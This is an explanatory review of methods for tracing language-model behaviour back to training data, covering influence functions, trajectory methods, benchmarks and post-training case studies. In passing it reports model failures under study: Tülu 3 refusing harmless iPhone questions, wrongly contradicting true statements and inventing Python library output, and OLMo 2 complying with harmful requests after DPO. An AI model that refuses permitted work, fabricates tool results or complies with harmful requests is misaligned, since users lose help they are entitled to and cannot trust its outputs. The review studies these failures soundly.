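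TrackStar estimates the curvature by measuring which directions are common among the compressed gradients, and it gives those directions less weight. It makes separate estimates for the training examples and the queries, then mixes them so that directions typical of the queries don't dominate the score. This could make a punctuation habit harder to trace, because the habit may be what the queries have in common. TrackStar needs one pass over the training data to fit its estimate, which Sindlinger and colleagues say only loosely approximates the true curvature.

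K-FAC is closer to the original formula. It starts from the Gauss-Newton matrix and assumes that weights in different layers don't interact, so each layer can have its own block of curvature. It also assumes that a layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its output, so two small matrices can replace each block. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has 10¹² entries and the two matrices together have 2 million. Fitting them takes one pass over the training data. A variant called EK-FAC takes another pass to correct some of the error from the second assumption.

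Sindlinger and colleagues tested how much these choices matter by scoring 500,000 sentences for 16 pairs of queries per grammatical feature. K-FAC and EK-FAC produced almost the same rankings, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97. The team also ran EK-FAC in another common way, processing the queries in batches with uncompressed training gradients. The correlation between these rankings and those from the compressed versions was only 0.20 to 0.75. Two programs that both use EK-FAC may therefore list quite different documents.

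### Following the training run

The methods so far look only at the finished model. Others use a record of how it was trained. TracIn goes through the steps in which the model trained on an example and adds up

*η* × (*q* · *g*)

where *η* is the step size and both gradients come from the model as it was at that step. Each term estimates how much that step reduced the loss on the query. GradSim is a simplified TracIn that uses only the final weights.

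TracIn does not account for how later training affects the change. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method that does, by multiplying the change by (1 − *ηH*) for every later step. In the example with four numbers, *H* is 1. If the step size *η* is 0.1, each later step leaves 90% of the change, so 35% remains after 10 steps and about 0.5% after 50. An example from early in training can therefore have a large TracIn score and almost no effect on the finished model.

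MAGIC calculates a document's effect without approximating the Hessian. It reruns training, saves the states it needs, and then works backwards through the run to find how the query's loss depends on the weight of each training example. SOURCE is a compromise that needs less compute. It divides the run into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) recommends the method closest to MAGIC that the user's compute allows. In its fine-tuning test on GPT-2, MAGIC's estimates matched the results of real retraining far better than those of the other methods.

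MAGIC is hard to apply to the pretraining of a large model because it has to go back through the training run for each query, and saving the states takes a lot of disk space. Both MAGIC and SOURCE also need intermediate versions of the model. The developers of open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen release only the final version, so outsiders can use these methods only on their own fine-tuning of those models.

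Many trajectory-based methods also assume plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with AdamW, which adjusts the step for each weight using running averages of past gradients. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared the estimates from both versions with exact reruns that left an example out of a single step. For GPT-2 at the lowest step size they tried, the rank correlation with the reruns was 0.48 for the plain version and 0.84 for the AdamW version. Larger steps and longer runs increased the remaining error, which is another reason to expect better results for fine-tuning than for pretraining.

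### Choosing what to measure

The query's gradient depends on what the investigator measures, which is usually the loss on the whole output. This works poorly for tracing a single dash in a long answer, because most of the gradient comes from the other words and reflects the topic.

Sindlinger and colleagues score each training example for a correct sentence and for an incorrect one that differs only in the grammatical feature under study, then subtract the second score from the first. For two of their four features, the score for the correct sentence alone was not enough. An investigator could study punctuation the same way by comparing a sentence that contains an em dash with the same sentence with a comma instead.

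The choice of loss function also affects the estimate. The standard loss on a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. The gradient of this loss contains the factor 1 − *p*, which is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.99 and 0.5 for a token with a probability of 0.5. Because a model confidently predicts a phrase it has learned well, this factor can shrink the contribution of the words that matter most. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* removes the factor by using the loss −log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) instead. Combined with counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, this change greatly increased the share of known sources that the methods found.

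A habit such as flattery or sarcasm can appear in many different sentences. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that tracing a single example output tends to find training text with similar wording, even if the investigator is interested in a broader trait. They replace the output with a concept vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the trait. They then set *q* to the gradient of how strongly the model's activity points in that direction, and leave the rest of the formula unchanged. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds, compared with 1,161 for the ordinary method. Simpler methods that skip the training gradients and use the vector as a probe were up to 20 times faster. All the concept-vector methods need a vector that accurately represents the trait.

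Users of Bergson, the software that Quirke and colleagues describe, can also have the model write several responses to a prompt. A second model scores how strongly each response shows the behaviour. Bergson combines these scores into a loss of the kind used in reinforcement learning and traces that loss to the training data. The results then depend on whether the second model can detect the habit.

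Influence functions can also estimate a document's effect on part of the model instead of on its output. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) does this for induction heads, small components that help a model continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and the model has just read "A" again, an induction head makes "B" more likely. The paper replaces the query's loss with a measure of how well a head continues such patterns, and includes only that head's weights in the formula.

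They then tested the scores by retraining Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. They selected the highest-scoring examples, at most 10%, from the stretch of training in which the heads form. Leaving these out delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random examples had little effect. The models' ability to use earlier text in a prompt rose and fell with the heads.

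The top examples included XML files, LaTeX documents, database rows and repeated meaningless strings such as "Aczg". A language model wrote programs to generate similar patterns, and adding the generated text increased head scores by 10% to 16% across the four model sizes. A general tendency to repeat a pattern may therefore come from text that looks nothing like the output an investigator wants to explain.

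However, the heads eventually reached similar strength whether the team removed the top examples, repeated them or left them unchanged. They also grew noticeably when the team left out a random 95% of the examples during part of the training. The high-scoring examples affected how quickly the heads formed, but the team concludes that the heads themselves are a "collective property" of the training data. The heads can therefore form without the documents ranked as most influential. The team also traced heads in OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but didn't retrain these models to check the results because it would have cost too much.

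### Objections and replies

The derivation assumes that training has reached the lowest point of the average loss and that only one such point exists. Neither assumption holds for large neural networks, because developers stop training before the loss has settled and many sets of weights can fit the data equally well. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

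Bae and colleagues investigated why the estimates differ from the results of retraining. They separated the gap into five parts:

- Retraining starts from random weights, whereas the formula describes a small change to the finished model.
- Damping keeps the estimated weights close to where they started.
- If training stopped early, retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.
- The formula uses a straight-line approximation.
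- Programs calculate the inverse Hessian only approximately.

The first three accounted for most of the gap in every task they tried. The last two were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues conclude that the formula gives a fairly accurate answer to a different question. It estimates which weights would minimise

(average change in the model's outputs) + (*λ*/2) × (change in weights)² − (1/*n*) × (loss on the example)

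The solution is called the proximal Bregman response function, after the measure it uses for changes in outputs. When no example is removed, the final model is already the best solution, even if training stopped early, so the derivation no longer needs a fully trained model. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses this version for large language models. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes it as an exact influence on the new objective rather than an approximation of the old one.

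This is a good defence of the mathematics, but it changes what the scores mean. The new objective describes a finished model that gets worse at one example while changing as little as possible otherwise. An investigator usually wants to know whether the model would have developed the habit if it had never seen the example. Bae and colleagues argue that the new scores still help find influential or mislabelled examples, which is plausible when only the ranking matters. The sizes of the scores are harder to interpret because they depend on the damping. In the example with four numbers, setting *λ* to 1 halves every predicted change in the mean, so removing 10 would appear to lower the mean only to 3.25.

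A single retrained model is an unreliable comparison because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore propose measuring how an example changes the distribution of outcomes across many runs. Suppose an odd phrase appears in 5% of a model's answers in every run. Adding a document might change this to 10% in half of the runs and 0% in the other half. The average would still be 5%, but the document would have had an effect. They also show that influence functions arise from this approach as a limiting case of methods that follow the training run, without assuming that the loss has a single lowest point. This gives the formula a better theoretical basis, but it doesn't explain why one particular model picked up a phrase.

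Odd phrases often occur in many copies, so the most serious difficulty in tracing them is estimating the effect of a group of examples. Quirke and colleagues state that the methods in their software assume a group's effect is roughly the sum of the individual effects. In the example with four numbers, removing 1 and 2 together raises the mean from 4 to 6.5, but the formula gives 5.25. Even adding up the true individual effects gives only 5.67, so a better approximation for single examples would not solve the problem.

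The Shapley value, a method from game theory, accounts for groups by averaging an example's effect over every possible combination of the others. But it requires a training run for each combination, so 40 documents would need more than a trillion runs. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) instead extends the objective of Bae and colleagues so that all members of a group change weight together. This helps only if the investigator already knows which documents belong together. If the copies of a phrase are not grouped, the objective penalises changes to the model's outputs on all the other copies, which makes each copy look unimportant.

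### Software in 2026

Bergson, from the research group EleutherAI and independent coauthors, is one of two free software libraries that make these methods available for large models. It includes MAGIC, SOURCE, EK-FAC and TrackStar. Its developers timed gradient collection for models with up to 12 billion parameters, using 10 million tokens of text and up to 16 graphics processors. They also used MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on 130 million tokens. They trained only a small set of added weights to reduce the computing resources needed.

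dattri-LLM handles larger models. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, ran gradient similarity, K-FAC and EK-FAC on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four graphics processors. In their own benchmark, it was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library. Part of the saving comes from storing gradients as two smaller tables, from which the software can recover the full gradient exactly. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs and a text of 512 tokens, the two tables take up a quarter of the space. For long texts the full gradient can be cheaper to work with, so the software chooses between the two forms for each layer and operation.

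These figures describe the size of the model, not the amount of text searched. Each run in the dattri-LLM benchmark scored 512 passages of 512 tokens, or about 262,000 tokens. MAI-Thinking-1's pretraining corpus is more than 100 million times larger. Sindlinger and colleagues worked with corpora of up to 5.6 billion tokens but scored a sample of about 5 million sentences, so their rankings could miss an influential sentence outside the sample.

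## Whether influence scores find the right documents

An influence method returns a ranked list of documents for any output, even if the ranking is poor. The list is hard to check because nobody knows which documents gave a large model its habits. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that a document can also score highly because it shares a feature with the output other than the one being traced, and that earlier studies of pretraining data did not rule this out. They therefore trained small models for which they knew roughly which documents were responsible.

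### Removing a feature and searching for it

The team chose a property of language, such as a grammatical construction, and trained two models from the same starting weights, one on the whole training corpus and the other only on the sentences without the property. They then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the correct and incorrect versions in pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". If only the model trained on the whole corpus preferred the correct version, they concluded that the preference came from the sentences with the property. For these pairs, they ranked the training sentences by how much more each one influenced the correct version than the incorrect one, and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

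The models had the design of GPT-2, with about 125 or 356 million weights, and trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed English text. The team studied four grammatical features:

- Quantifiers after "there": "There are few cars" is correct, but "There are all cars" is not.
- Reflexives, as in the example with "himself".
- Questions with "which": "Which girls ran?" is correct, but "Which ran girls?" is not.
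- Negative polarity items, which are words like "anymore" that usually need a negation or a question. "I'm not playing anymore" is correct, but "I'm playing anymore" is not.

They also studied facts that connect two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. They counted a model as knowing a fact only if it ranked the right answer first in three differently worded sentences. The openly licensed text supported few of the facts in their test, so they trained another model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

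The table shows the grammar results for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

| Feature | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, filtered model | Pairs used | Removed sentences in top ten: GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98% | 91% | 69 | 77% | 78% | 86% |
| Negative polarity items | 86% | 54% | 33 | 35% | 45% | 51% |
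| Questions with "which" | 59% | 45% | 191 | 37% | 15% | 50% |
| Reflexives | 75% | 50% | 354 | 12% | 20% | 30% |

K-FAC, the closest of the three to the original formula, did best on every grammatical feature. TrackStar did best on facts, but in the openly licensed corpus at most 35% of its top ten sentences named both entities, and in Wikipedia at most 26% did.

For reflexives and polarity items, removing the sentences lowered accuracy to about chance, which is good evidence that the models had learned from them. Even the full model had barely learned the "which" questions. The filtered model still got 91% of the "there" pairs right, perhaps because the filter missed some sentences. In a hand-checked sample, it caught only 78% of those it should have removed.

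The evidence is weaker for facts. For 3,221 of the facts, Wikipedia had at least ten sentences naming both entities. The filtered model got 261 of these wrong that the full model had got right, but 158 right that the full model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute some of the gains to the loss of competing answers. Removing sentences about Warsaw, for example, makes it a less likely wrong answer for the capital of the Czech Republic. Because so many answers changed in the opposite direction, some of the 261 losses may also have had causes other than the missing sentences, in which case the search had the wrong target for those facts.

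The fact search was also easier than a search of the full Wikipedia corpus, because the team added all the relevant sentences for each fact to its sample of 5 million. The full corpus has almost 40 times as many other sentences that could rank in the top ten, so searching it would probably have found fewer of the relevant ones.

Small choices in the test changed the results too. The model's vocabulary splits "himself" into two tokens but has single tokens for the other reflexives, which affects the probability of a whole sentence. Correcting for sentence length raised K-FAC's share for reflexives from 30% to 46%. Its share for polarity items fell from 51% to 28%, but only eight pairs were left. The three methods stayed in the same order, so their ranking is more reliable than any single percentage. Each result also comes from only one training run.

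BM25, the keyword formula, recovered reflexives perfectly. It matched the best influence method on "which" questions and did worse on everything else. The perfect score is less impressive because the team had identified reflexive sentences by searching for words like "himself". The two sentences in each pair differ only in that word, so a keyword search was almost certain to find sentences from the removed set.

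The test put BM25 at a disadvantage on facts. Subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" cancels out "Paris", so the formula mostly ranks sentences by whether they mention France. BM25 did substantially better when the team used only the score for the correct sentence.

### What the other high-scoring sentences were

Most of the other sentences in K-FAC's top ten for grammar were related to the feature. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could support "the boy hurt himself", presumably because both link "boy" to a masculine word. Sentences with a negation but no polarity item could support "I'm not playing anymore". For reflexives, training on more text put more of these related sentences and fewer actual reflexives in the top ten.

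The sentences that did have the feature usually contained the same key word as the test sentence. For the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, this was true of 96% of the reflexive sentences that K-FAC found and 79% of those with polarity items. The scores rarely found sentences with a different word from the same grammatical category, such as "ever" when the test sentence contained "anymore".

For facts in Wikipedia, 66% of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten named only one of the fact's two entities, and 19% named both. A sentence that only mentions Paris can make "Paris" a more likely answer in general without stating where Paris is. About 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The team attributes these fragments to the step that scales all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. A smaller share had the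 right relation with the wrong name or no name, as in "capital of".

These sentences could be mistakes by the method or real influences that the team's categories missed. The experiment cannot distinguish the two, because the team judged the related sentences by their content and did not retrain a model without them. A share of 30% does not mean that the other 70% were wrong. A high share also does not show that each recovered sentence mattered, since the retraining test removed the whole set at once.

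The tendency of influence scores to favor identical words can both help and hinder the tracing of a stylistic habit. A ranking for a sentence with an em dash would probably contain many other sentences with em dashes, which would be reasonable but would not explain why the model uses them so often. Scare quotes are harder to trace because the same characters also enclose speech and titles, and a method that matches characters may not separate these uses.

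A document might also support a habit without containing it. If "his knee" can support "himself", sentences that put an aside in brackets might support a habit of using dashes. This is only an analogy, because the experiment did not test punctuation, but it is a reason not to dismiss a high-scoring document just because it does not contain the habit.

The design also works only if a program can pick out the sentences that show the habit, and if the model learned the habit from those sentences instead of from the combined effect of many others. A program can pick out em dashes but not sarcasm, and the model may not have learned either habit from the sentences that show it.

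### Why earlier studies disagree

Influence functions had a mixed record before 2026. Sindlinger and colleagues review this earlier work, beginning with Grosse and colleagues (2023), who first applied the method to large language models. After reading the top-ranked documents, Grosse and colleagues concluded that the scores depended more on surface wording than on meaning, but they also reported more abstract connections in larger models.

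In 2025, Chang and colleagues introduced TrackStar and found that it was worse than BM25 at retrieving documents that state a given fact. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the influential documents supported the answer by making a name or a relation more likely, without stating the fact. This explanation fits the many single-name sentences in the newer experiment.

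Ruis and colleagues, also in 2025, used EK-FAC on models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Documents that supported a fact appeared in the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases. Their main conclusion, also the title of their paper, is that procedural knowledge in pretraining drives reasoning. If so, a document that demonstrates a method can influence an answer it does not contain.

However, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* notes that BM25 beat influence functions on some benchmarks and lost to them on others, and that these benchmarks differed in too many ways to show why. Its own benchmark changes one property of the data at a time. The team fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model, on invented information that it could not have seen before. The documents taught functions that always return the same value in one task, and rules for sending objects to queues in the other,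 for example according to whether a vehicle had stalled.

Each fact had between 1 and 50 supporting documents, all worded differently. The team measured how many of these documents a method ranked at the top. For a fact with 50 documents, they counted how many were in the top 50.

On the function task, TRAK, another method that uses compressed gradients, found about 90% of the documents when each fact had only one, but fewer than 10% when each fact had 50. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%, and the other gradient methods never exceeded 35%. Adding decoys that used the query's wording but described a different function reduced TRAK's share to almost zero. On the queue task, no gradient method found more than 32%. BM25 did well on both tasks because the function names and rule conditions were distinctive words that appeared in both the query and its sources.

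This explains much of the disagreement. Keyword search works when the output shares rare words with its source, and gradient methods get worse as the number of supporting documents grows. A stylistic habit is hard for both methods to trace, because it may come from countless documents that share nothing unusual except the habit.

The team traced much of the gradient methods' failure to averaging across a document's tokens. Only a few tokens state the fact, and the rest dilute their scores. In one test with decoys, comparing plain gradients found 1% of the right documents. Counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised this to 30%. The alternative loss described earlier, which does not shrink the gradients of confident predictions, raised it to 35% on its own. Both changes together raised it to 100%.

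Across six methods, the combination improved the average result by 35 to 72 percentage points. It might help with punctuation, where a single mark is easily lost among the other tokens. But the benchmark used only one-token answers, and an investigator who doesn't already know the sources has no clear way to decide how many tokens to count.

### Checking the scores by removing data

A method can find documents that look right without measuring their effect correctly. *Elucidating the Design Space* therefore includes a retraining test on an older fact-tracing benchmark. The team removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how much its factual accuracy fell. A larger drop means the method found documents that mattered more. With the original loss, the largest removal lowered accuracy by 8% for TRAK and 30% for EK-FAC. The alternative loss increased the drop to 40%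 for TRAK, and combining it with selecting the top tokens increased the drop to 46% for EK-FAC. Selecting the top tokens made a difference of at most six points, so the change in loss seems to apply more widely.

Deng and colleagues checked methods that follow the training run against exact reruns. They distinguish between errors that arise because the formula describes a different training procedure and errors that arise because it approximates the right one. Hardware rounding adds a small error and would also affect real retraining.

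The main mismatch was that the estimates assumed plain gradient descent. Accounting for AdamW improved them for a fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, as it had for GPT-2. At the smallest step size, the rank correlation with the reruns rose from 0.33 to 0.67. At the largest, it rose only from 0.16 to 0.28, which is too low to trust any one document's rank.

Most of the remaining error came from assuming that each training step responds linearly to a small change, and this error builds up over later steps. In small image classifiers, the estimates ranked examples seen near the end of training almost perfectly, but ranked those seen early much less well. Early pretraining text is therefore the hardest to trace with these methods.

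Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that predicts the error for each example without retraining. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true errors in the image classifiers. If it worked as well for language models, an investigator could at least tell which scores to distrust.

### Attributing a style

The tests so far concern grammar and facts. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) also examined literary style. Its method, DABGO, reverses the usual approach by measuring how training on the output affects the model's predictions of the training text. It trains one copy of the model for ten steps to make the output more likely, and another for ten steps to make it less likely. It then calculates both copies' loss on every training passage and ranks the passages by the difference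 between the two losses, largest first.

This method assumes that influence is roughly symmetrical, so that a passage strongly affected by the output also strongly affected the output. The influence formula gives this assumption some support, because the score stays the same when the two gradients are swapped, provided the curvature matrix is symmetric.

The team trained one small GPT-2-style model on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and another on 2 million tokens of books from Project Gutenberg. For each generated text, they trained the model for one more step on the passages that a method ranked highest, then measured how much the probability of the text changed. The table gives this change as a percentage of the original probability. Gecko is a search method that compares texts by their overall meaning.

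| Method | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 20 | Books, top 1 | Books, top 7 | Books, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 2 | 9 | 43 | 45 | 43 |
| BM25 | 159 | 68 | 76 | 110 | 104 |
| TrackStar | 4 | 10 | 62 | 51 | 61 |
| Gecko | 44 | 15 | 128 | 291 | 259 |
| DABGO | 134 | 77 | 98 | 236 | 471 |

DABGO did better than BM25 and TrackStar on the books, but worse than Gecko when the team used only one, three or seven passages. How the effect changes with the number of passages may matter more for questions of style. On Wikipedia, DABGO's top passage had a larger effect than its top 20 together, whereas on the books the effect grew as the team added passages. Berdoz and colleagues take this as a sign that stylistic influence is usually spread over many passages.

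But the measure counts a change in either direction, so a passage that makes the text less likely also improves the score. It also measures the effect of seeing a passage again, which can differ from the effect of never having seen it. The team therefore retrained the book model without the top 20, 50 or 100 passages for four texts it had generated. Removing DABGO's choices raised the loss on those texts more than removing the other methods' choices did. This is better evidence, but it covers only four texts.

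It is also unclear how much of the result concerns style. One prompt came from a novel by Edward P. Roe, and both DABGO and Gecko returned a passage from the same book. The generated text and DABGO's passage are both first-person accounts of a battle. DABGO highlighted several instances of "I", which may reflect style, but also "flag" and "bullets", which reflect the subject. The team would have needed texts on the same subject in different styles to isolate a habit. DABGO also has to process the entire corpus twice for each output, which its developers call impractical for industrial models.

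A larger test looked at toxic language, which is also a general tendency and not a single fact. Coalson and colleagues (2025), as described by Matlin and colleagues, used EK-FAC to trace toxicity in Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million weights that they trained on a billion tokens of web text. Removing the top-ranked 10% of documents reduced toxicity by 10% at most. Removing half reduced it by 33% but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

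Common function words, such as "the" and "of", raised the influence scores of unrelated documents, and isolated tokens with extreme scores did the same for harmless text. Coalson and colleagues subtracted the scores for non-toxic text and looked for clusters of high-scoring tokens instead of whole documents. Penalising these tokens, about 2% of the total, during pretraining reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10.

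Punctuation marks are as common as function words, so they could inflate scores in the same way. This is another reason to subtract the scores for a similar text without the habit. Training a model to avoid toxic words could reduce their use regardless of where it learned them, so the success of the penalty does not prove that the selected tokens caused the original toxicity.

### From small models to large ones

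Coalson and colleagues give the most direct evidence that results can carry over to larger models. They selected the tokens with the 160-million-weight model, and penalising the same tokens also worked in models with up to a billion weights. However, all the models trained on the same text, which Matlin and colleagues note leaves open whether the property behind the selection would hold in another corpus.

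The other experiments were much smaller in scale than current systems. Sindlinger and colleagues trained models on at most 5.6 billion tokens, while MAI-Thinking-1's pretraining used more than 5,000 times as many. Deng and colleagues used models with at most a billion weights. The benchmark with invented facts used a model with 4 billion weights, but tested only what the model learned in fine-tuning.

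The percentages from these experiments are therefore a poor guide to what a search would find for a large model. The difficulties are more likely to carry over to large models. Ruis and colleagues tested models with up to 35 billion weights and often failed to find documents supporting a fact. Larger corpora also contain more repeated and similarly worded text, which made the gradient methods perform worse in the controlled tests.

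Model size may also change which documents matter. The reflexive results and the earlier work by Grosse, Ruis and their colleagues all suggest that influence becomes more abstract as models grow. In a large model, the highest-scoring documents for a stylistic habit might look even less like the output and be harder to judge by reading.

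## Tracing a habit to fine-tuning data

Post-training data is much easier to search than a pretraining corpus because there is far less of it and its examples have a regular form, usually a prompt with a response. Developers know which dataset an example came from and what they wanted it to teach, and they can often retrain the model without it. If they save a copy of the model after each training stage, an investigator can also check at which stage a habit appeared.

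The fine-tuning data can still be misleading, because an example may teach something its creators never intended. When a habit appears during post-training, the fine-tuning examples may also have only brought out something already latent in the base model.

### Accidental links between format and behaviour

Developers assemble post-training data from separate datasets, each with its own purpose. The requests in a coding dataset may happen to be very formal, and the model may then learn to answer formal requests with code. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) names this kind of accidental lesson after the "chunks" of data that produce it.

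They mainly studied Tülu 3, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that Ai2 post-trained on public data. In one of its mathematics datasets, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets. About 65% of the responses in that dataset use sympy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so it sometimes makes up the library's output. When the team added LaTeX to questions from another source without changing the questions' meaning, the model used sympy 50% more often and got more answers wrong.

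Closed models have similar quirks. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "no" all 20 times it was asked "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never when asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?". Its training may have linked some feature of the wording to contradicting the user. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic does not release the training data.

### From a strange answer to a dataset

To find such failures, Murray and colleagues built SURF, which needs only a model's answers. The user describes a kind of failure, for example contradicting people who are right. SURF draws on a list of prompt attributes, short descriptions such as "The query is in Russian", which a language model extracted from Tülu 3's SFT prompts. In each round, the program picks up to five attributes at a time and has a model write prompts that fit them, typically 360 in all. A judge model scores the answers from 0 to 100 for how badly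 they fail. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and gives each attribute the weight

weight = sum of the scores of the kept prompts that have this attribute

Suppose "asks about an invention" applies to two kept prompts, which scored 90 and 80, and "is in Russian" applies to one that scored 70. Their weights are the summed scores, 170 and 70, so the next round picks the first more than twice as often. The team typically ran 15 of these searches in parallel, for up to 20 rounds each.

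SURF found unjustified contradictions in every model the team tested. They made up 85% of the 75 results for Tülu 3, 52% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 23% for GPT-5.1 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures are a poor guide to ordinary use, since the program looks for prompts that cause failures. But when the team reworded the prompts for a range of failures and sampled 100 answers to each version, the average failure rate was generally still in the tens of percent.

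A second tool, TURF, works backwards from a bad answer to SFT examples that may explain it. A language model first writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every training response. Software converts the descriptions into lists of numbers, so that it can measure how similar they are, and sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups. TURF then takes the bad answer through four steps:

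1. One model describes the answer without knowing what is wrong with it, and another picks the three descriptions most responsible for the failure.
2. For each of these, the program retrieves the 1,000 most similar response descriptions from the training data.
3. It counts how often each group of prompt descriptions occurs among the retrieved examples.
4. It checks which features of the failing prompt belong to these groups, and reports the one with the highest count as the likely trigger.

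The model in the first step must not be told what the failure is, because a judge that has been told tends to write things like "didn't follow instructions", which is useless for a search.

Tülu 3 once answered a question about language with code. TURF connected the code to "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary" in the prompt, a group with a count of 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the SFT data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding dataset. Sometimes a keyword search is enough. When Tülu 3 refused harmless questions about the iPhone 13, a search for the name found several training examples of refusals to give the phone's technical details.

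A high count shows only that a type of prompt and a type of response occur together in the data. To test for a cause, Murray and colleagues retrained models. Their most detailed case is Tülu 3's habit of rejecting true statements. If a user asks when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, the model may reply that he did not invent it. Its SFT data includes coconot, a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to challenge users. About 250 of these ask when someone invented something they had nothing to do with, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and the responses say that the person did not invent it. Within this group, a model can predict the denial from the wording of the question just as well as from the facts.

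The team trained models on different numbers of these denials and added different numbers of questions about real inventions with normal answers. Removing denials and adding real inventions each made the model reject fewer true claims, while every version still rejected more than 90% of false ones. Leaving out coconot also lowered the rate of wrong denials. The 250 near-identical questions therefore explain part of the habit, and more general training in disagreement explains another part. An investigator who looked only for questions about inventions would have missed the second part.

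The same method gave an even clearer answer for the phrase "I hope it is correct", which Tülu 3 often uses to end its solutions to two-part mathematics problems. More than 100,000 SFT examples contain this pattern, and the phrase appears in the responses to 93% of the problems with parts numbered 1 and 2. Models trained on the same problems without the phrase never used it, and models trained on a mixture used it at a rate that depended on the proportions. This is strong evidence that the phrase came from SFT rather than pretraining.

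Murray and colleagues observed these habits in the finished Tülu 3 but traced them only to SFT data. Later training stages strengthened some and weakened others without a clear pattern, and generally did not remove them. Wrong denials also became less common when a question about an invention followed earlier exchanges, even when those exchanges were themselves denials. An investigator trying to reproduce an odd answer should therefore use the same surrounding text, because not seeing the answer in a different context doesn't show that the habit is absent.

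### Comparing habits and examples through activations

TURF depends on how well a language model describes the examples. Two 2026 studies from Goodfire, a company that researches the inner workings of AI models, instead use the model's activations, which are the numbers it calculates internally as it reads text.

Both studies concern direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of post-training that usually follows SFT. Each DPO example consists of a prompt, an accepted response and a rejected one, and training makes the accepted response more likely relative to the rejected one. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) examines OLMo 2 7B, which Ai2 trained with DPO on 378,341 pairs of responses. Twenty language models wrote the responses, and GPT-4o graded them. The highest-graded response became the accepted one, and a random other response the rejected one.

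After DPO, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, such as "no more than 50 words". Without that instruction, it usually refused. The SFT version almost always refused with or without the instruction, so the change must have come from DPO.

To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri turned both the habit and the training pairs into vectors, or lists of numbers. They had the SFT model read every response and averaged its activations over the response's tokens. The two kinds of vector are

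habit vector = (average for the DPO model's response) − (average for the SFT model's response)

pair vector = (average for the accepted response) − (average for the rejected response)

A pair vector shows the direction in which the pair should push the model, and the habit vector shows the direction in which the model actually moved. Cosine similarity measures how well they agree:

score = (*h* · *d*) / (length of *h* × length of *d*)

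where *h* is the habit vector and *d* the pair vector. Suppose the activations were only two numbers long and the habit vector were (4, 3). A pair with the vector (3, 4) would score 24/25 = 0.96, so training on it should push the model almost the same way. A pair with (−3, 4) would score 0 and count as unrelated, and one with (−4, −3) would score −1 and push against the habit. In the real data, the highest scores were about 0.59. Most of those pairs had a harmful or explicit prompt, an accepted response that complied and a rejected response that refused.

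The team averaged the habit vectors of 150 prompts, ranked all the pairs and ran DPO again from the SFT model. Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, reduced the rate of harmful responses on a separate set of 120 prompts by 63%, to 2.9%. Swapping the accepted and rejected responses in those pairs instead reduced the rate by 78% but slightly lowered mathematics scores. According to Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the web version of the study, removing the data from the four worst of the 20 source models reduced harmful responses by 84%.

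Each run changed only the preference data, so the results are direct evidence that the pairs contributed to the habit. Swapping a pair teaches the model to refuse as well as removing a lesson in complying, so the figure for swapping doesn't measure how much the original pairs contributed. The error margins reflect differences between prompts, not between repeated training runs. Two other methods, a language model that judged toxicity and a gradient method similar to the ones in earlier sections, did better when the team removed only a small number of pairs. But the activation method cost only about $30 for the whole dataset, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge.

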